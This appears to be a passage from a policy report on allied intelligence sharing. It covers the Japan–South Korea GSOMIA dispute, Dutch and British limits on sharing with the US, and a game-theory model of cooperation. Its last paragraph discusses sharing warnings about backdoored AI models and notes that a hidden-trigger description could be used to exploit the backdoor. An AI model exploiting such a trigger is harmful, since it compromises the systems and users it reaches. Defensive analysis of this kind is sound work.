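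Allies can respond by relying less on American models, but this has drawbacks for the alliance too. The European Commission has proposed more European computing infrastructure, and a group of British defence and technology companies plans a "fully sovereign" frontier model. Such projects take years, and until they succeed, their users may have weaker tools than attackers. A European government with an excellent model of its own could also copy the American policy and test the model at home before letting CISA see it.

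Other countries may choose open models, which nobody can switch off from abroad. Many of the most popular are Chinese, and RUSI notes that Singapore's national AI programme already builds on Alibaba's Qwen. An ally that switched to a Chinese model to escape American control would take on the risks that worried governments about DeepSeek and give the model access to sensitive code.

Some independence would still strengthen the group. Another American order would do European defenders less damage if they had a second good model, even a somewhat weaker one. Many governments seem to be heading for a mix of American technology and alternatives. A.J. Bhadelia of the Canadian AI company Cohere told Axios that these governments plan to join Pax Silica, use American technology where they can, and "build around what we can’t". The EU joined Pax Silica in the same month as the order.

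A head start with a fixed end would address much of the disagreement. Suppose American agencies had a new model to themselves for 30 days, and approved allied defenders then received it automatically. The German company in the earlier example would finish its repairs on day 90, just as attackers got their own model, instead of on day 150. Washington could still exclude an ally with poor security, but it would have to say in advance who qualified and what they had to do to keep access. Allies could not know either under its existing framework, which was unpublished.

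## When allies hold intelligence back

Governments withhold both intelligence and technology from their allies, usually without announcing it. Three cases of withheld intelligence became public, one between Japan and South Korea in 2019 and two in 2025, when Dutch and British services reportedly limited what they told the United States. None was about AI, but a warning about a poisoned model would have to pass between the same governments, often through the same agencies.

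### Japan and South Korea

In November 2016 Japan and South Korea signed the General Security of Military Information Agreement (GSOMIA), which let them exchange secrets directly, mainly about North Korean missiles. Until then they had passed such information through the United States. The agreement renewed automatically every year unless one side gave 90 days' notice.

A dispute over history and trade nearly ended it. In 2018 South Korea's Supreme Court ordered Japanese companies to compensate Koreans they had forced to work during the Second World War. Japan considered the matter settled by a 1965 treaty. On 1 July 2019 Japan announced tighter export controls, effective 4 July, on three materials used to make chips and screens (EY, 2019). Tokyo cited national security and denied that it was retaliating. The figures in The Daily Star's *The high-tech trade dispute rooted in Japan’s wartime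 history* show why the choice of materials alarmed Seoul.

| Material | Use | Japan's share of world output | Share of South Korea's imports that came from Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluorinated polyimide | Screens | About 90% | 94% |
| Photoresist | Putting circuit patterns on chips | About 90% | 92% |
| Hydrogen fluoride | Etching chips | About 70% | 44% |

South Korea had bought only $144 million of these materials from Japan in the first five months of the year, but its chipmakers could not easily replace them. Japan's exports of hydrogen fluoride to South Korea fell by 83.7%, from about 2,900 tons in June to 479 in July (The Japan Times, 2019). Tokyo did not approve the first shipment under the new rules until the end of August (Jin, 2019, *Japan allows first exports of hydrogen fluoride to South Korea*). The damage was narrower than South Koreans had feared. Makioka and Zhang (2024)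 found in *The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade* that the controls sharply reduced exports of hydrogen fluoride but not of the other two materials.

On 2 August Japan also decided to remove South Korea from its list of trusted trading partners. Seoul announced on 22 August that it would end GSOMIA. It argued that Japan had changed the basis of their security cooperation by treating South Korea as a risk, so exchanging military secrets no longer served its interests.

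The United States, an ally of both countries, wanted them to keep the agreement. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo said he was disappointed, and in November Defense Secretary Mark Esper went to Seoul and warned that North Korea and China would benefit from the split. On 22 November, hours before the agreement was due to expire, South Korea suspended its notice, and Japan agreed to reopen talks on export controls.

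GSOMIA therefore never lapsed, but for more than three years Seoul reserved the right to end it at any time. The two countries' leaders met in Tokyo in March 2023, and South Korea formally withdrew its notice within days. Japan lifted the special controls on the three materials that month and put South Korea back on its trusted list in July.

South Korea used the agreement to put pressure on Japan over trade, much as Washington had used intelligence sharing to press allies over Huawei. South Korea had not accused Japan of leaking or misusing its secrets. The pressure led to talks but not a quick end to the controls. The case shows that a dispute over chip materials can spread to intelligence on an unrelated subject, a risk for any government that restricts supplies to an ally.

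### The Dutch services

In April 2025 Dutch journalists found that the Netherlands' two intelligence services had not reduced their cooperation with the United States. One source told them, "In some matters, cooperation is essential," according to DutchNews' *Security services still sharing data with US despite concerns* (2025). Six months later the heads of both services told the newspaper de Volkskrant that they had become more selective.

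*Dutch intelligence services now share less information with US* (DutchNews, 2025) quotes Peter Reesink, who ran the military service, as saying, "That we sometimes don't tell things anymore, that is true." Erik Akerboom, his civilian counterpart, said the services now decided case by case what to share. He was worried about human rights violations and about politicisation, in which leaders bend intelligence to suit their politics. DutchNews connects the change to President Trump's dismissal of senior officials for disloyalty and his use of lawsuits against journalists, judges and universities.

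The two Dutch intelligence chiefs would not say what their services had stopped sharing. Citing the Financial Times, Himes and Castro (2025), two Democrats on the US House intelligence committee, wrote that it included intelligence on Russia. Some sharing clearly continued, since the chiefs could not rule out that raw data about Dutch citizens still reached the United States. The Dutch services were also exchanging more with a group of northern European services, including those of Britain, Germany, France and Poland, because of the war in Ukraine.

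This is the best-documented of the three cases in one respect, because the people responsible described it on the record. But the interview does not show how many reports the services had held back. The chiefs may also have wanted Washington to know that its conduct had consequences.

Washington was withholding intelligence from its allies too. In July 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, reportedly marked all information about the Russia–Ukraine peace talks NOFORN, which kept it even from the other Five Eyes countries (Novaya Gazeta Europe, 2025, citing CBS News).

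### Britain and the drug boats

Britain has territories in the Caribbean and for years helped the US Coast Guard find boats suspected of carrying drugs. The Coast Guard would stop the boats, detain the crews and seize the drugs. In September 2025 the US military began destroying such boats instead.

After the United States began striking boats, Britain stopped supplying intelligence on them, according to unnamed sources quoted in *UK suspends some intelligence sharing with US over boat strike concerns* (Bertrand, 2025). British officials believed the strikes were illegal and feared that the Americans would use British information to choose targets. When CNN published the report on 11 November, the halt had lasted more than a month and the strikes had killed 76 people.

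A state that knowingly helps another break international law can share responsibility for the breach. Just Security's *The International Law Obligation of States to Stop Intelligence Support* argues that this obliged countries to stop helping with the strikes. Lord Beamish, who chairs parliament's intelligence committee, told the House of Lords that Britain's own principles forbid sharing intelligence if it leads to extrajudicial killing (Hansard, 2025).

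Such conditions are not new. John Brennan, a former CIA director, told the House of Lords International Relations and Defence Committee that British officials had asked about American rules of engagement before helping to target al-Qaeda (*The UK’s future relationship with the US*, 2025). Originator control, which limits whom a recipient may share intelligence with, would not have solved the problem over the boats, because the British were worried about what the recipient itself would do.

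The official denials were weaker than they sounded. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called CNN's account a "false story", according to Reuters' *Rubio denies reporting that UK cut off intel sharing over boat strikes*. But he also said that no change had impeded American operations, which could be true even if Britain had stopped sharing some intelligence. Downing Street did not deny the report, according to Daily Sabah's *UK halts sharing some intel with US over deadly Caribbean strikes*. In December Lord Hanson, a Home Office minister, told the Lords that Rubio and the British foreign secretary had both dismissed the reports, but he declined to discuss details.

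Most likely, Britain did stop sharing intelligence on this one subject and both governments preferred to play it down. British ministers were saying publicly that the legality of the strikes was a matter for the United States, according to Westminster Brief. They could hardly confirm that they had stopped helping because they thought the strikes were illegal. Even Himes and Castro, who sat on the committee that oversees American intelligence, had to ask Gabbard whether the reports were true.

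Most cooperation continued. Lord Hanson said the Five Eyes arrangements were continuing, and Lord Beamish, just back from Washington, said sharing was as strong as ever. British sailors served on US Navy ships in the Caribbean during the months of the strikes, according to Action on Armed Violence's *UK military personnel served on US warships in Caribbean during strikes*. Their presence suggests that Britain wanted to avoid one kind of legal liability without ending the wider military relationship.

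American officials expected little harm from the British halt because they had other sources. The Week's *UK, Colombia halt intel to US over boat attacks* reports that Colombia had supplied about 85% of the actionable intelligence used by the American-led task force in the region. On the day CNN's report appeared, Colombia's president ordered his security services to suspend contact with their American counterparts, though his ministers soon said cooperation would continue with conditions.

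Canada kept working with the US Coast Guard but told the United States not to use Canadian intelligence for deadly strikes, according to Bertrand's sources.

### Were cyber warnings affected?

No known evidence shows that any of these disputes interrupted warnings about cyber attacks. GSOMIA stayed in force, and the reported British halt concerned only boats. On 5 November 2025, about a month into that halt, Sir David Omand told the Lords committee that intelligence sharing with the United States was "as good as it ever was". He singled out the joint warnings that British and American cyber agencies had issued about the Chinese hacking campaigns known as Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon. Omand, who once ran GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency, is retired and was giving his own impression.

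Allied governments also continued to publish together in 2026, releasing the guidance on AI supply chains in March and the guide to handling vulnerability reports in July. But these texts contain little or no secret intelligence, so they would probably have appeared even if the spy services were sharing less.

The Dutch case is the least clear, because the two services that became more selective about sharing also investigate foreign hackers, and their chiefs did not say whether cyber intelligence was exempt. The services still publish some of their findings, and AIVD, the civilian service, lists a warning about a rise in Chinese attacks on devices at the edge of networks. American defenders can read such a warning, but they would not see what the services had left out to protect a source.

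Sharing a cyber warning can put its source at great risk. In 2018 Dutch journalists revealed that their country's civilian intelligence service had broken into the network of the Russian hacking group Cozy Bear years earlier, watched its members at work, and alerted the Americans to their attacks. A careless remark by an official in Washington could have ended that access. A service that doubts that its partner will handle such material carefully has reason to send only the hash of a malicious file, or nothing.

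### Planning for less American help

In 2026 Britain again restricted its help to the United States, this time openly. When American and Israeli forces attacked Iran on 28 February, Britain at first refused to let the Americans use its bases, then allowed it only for defensive operations, according to the House of Lords International Relations and Defence Committee's *Adjusting to new realities* (2026). The restriction applied to bases rather than intelligence, but the government again distinguished between acts it could lawfully support and acts it could not.

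The committee was cautiously optimistic that American intelligence professionals would withstand political pressure, but it recommended that British agencies plan for a situation "in which political directives render the US a less reliable partner". A month earlier, the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy had gone further, urging the government to move away from its heavy dependence on the United States for intelligence. The cabinet minister who gave evidence to that committee did not accept that the relationship needed "de-risking".

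By September the Atlantic Council's *Without allies and partners, the US risks being alienated* (2026) described a trend among American allies towards greater autonomy in intelligence. There is no known announcement that the Dutch services have returned to their old practice or that Britain has resumed sharing intelligence on the boats.

### Why sharing can stop when both sides gain from it

A simple model from game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choices, helps explain why distrust is so damaging. Suppose two allies can each send the other one secret warning per round. The sender loses 3 points, because the warning might expose its source, and the receiver gains 5. If both share, each gains 5 − 3 = 2 points.

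Either ally could do better for one round by accepting a warning and sending nothing, which would save it 3. But suppose the other ally then stops sharing for good. The first ally loses 2 in every later round, and how much that matters depends on how it values the future. If it values each round at 0.8 of the one before, the loss is

2 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.8² + 2 × 0.8³ + … = 8

Saving 3 now is not worth losing 8 later, so both allies keep sharing. The same calculation for other costs gives these results:

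| Cost of sharing | Each ally's gain per round if both share | Saved by withholding now | Future gains lost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 8 | Sharing continues |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 | Could go either way |
| 4.5 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 2 | Sharing stops |

The limit is 0.8 × 5 = 4. Suppose each ally starts to fear that the other will leak its warnings or use them for a political purpose, and this raises its expected loss from sharing to 4.5. Both would still gain 0.5 a round if they kept sharing. But because 4.5 is above the limit, each can do better by withholding, and each knows that the other can too, so they stop sharing.

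Doubts about the future have the same effect. At a cost of 3, sharing stops if the allies value the next round at less than 0.6 of the present one, perhaps because they expect the relationship to break down. But Dafydd Townley of the University of Portsmouth told the Lords committee that the current US administration might be a temporary departure, and that the 2028 election would be the real test. An ally that agrees with him has reason to keep sharing through a few bad years.

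### What the model leaves out

Real partners are rarely equal, and each ally's limit depends on what it receives. An ally that gains 12 a round from American intelligence would keep sharing until its own loss from sharing reached 0.8 × 12 = 9.6. Britain depends heavily on the United States, which may help explain why it reportedly stopped sharing on only one subject. The model also treats sharing as all or nothing, but Britain could hold back intelligence on boats and still send warnings about Chinese hackers.

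The law does not fit the model well either. A minister who believes that sharing intelligence would make Britain complicit in unlawful killing is not supposed to weigh that against the value of the intelligence Britain gets in return, because sharing would be illegal however valuable that intelligence was.

In the model, each ally notices at once when the other holds something back. In practice, the Americans would find it hard to tell whether the Dutch were withholding a report or had nothing to send. This uncertainty makes withholding safer and sharing more fragile than in the model. It can also cause undeserved suspicion, since an ally may think an American officer who marks a report NOFORN out of habit is following a policy of withholding.

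The model has only two players, but the United States strongly influenced the dispute between Japan and South Korea. At a cost of 4.5, an ally gains a net 4.5 − 2 = 2.5 by withholding. If the penalty for offending Washington is larger than that, the ally keeps sharing. Even with this penalty added, the model explains South Korea's reversal better than its original decision, because Seoul made that decision to win a trade dispute, not to protect a source.

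Allies also forgive each other, which the model rules out. Japan and South Korea restored their agreement in full after more than three years. Some professionals keep cooperating throughout a dispute. Omand recalled that during the Suez crisis of 1956, when relations between the British and American leaders were at their worst, GCHQ and the NSA kept working closely together on the Soviet intervention in Hungary.

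Conditions like Canada's can make sharing worthwhile again if a promise about how the receiver will use a warning reduces the cost from 4.5 to 3.5, provided the giver believes the promise. Such a promise is easiest to believe when the information has few uses except defence. For example, a defender can use the hash of a backdoored AI model to find the file, but an attacker can do very little with it. A description of the hidden trigger is harder to share on trust, because a receiving agency could use it to exploit the backdoor in someone else's system.
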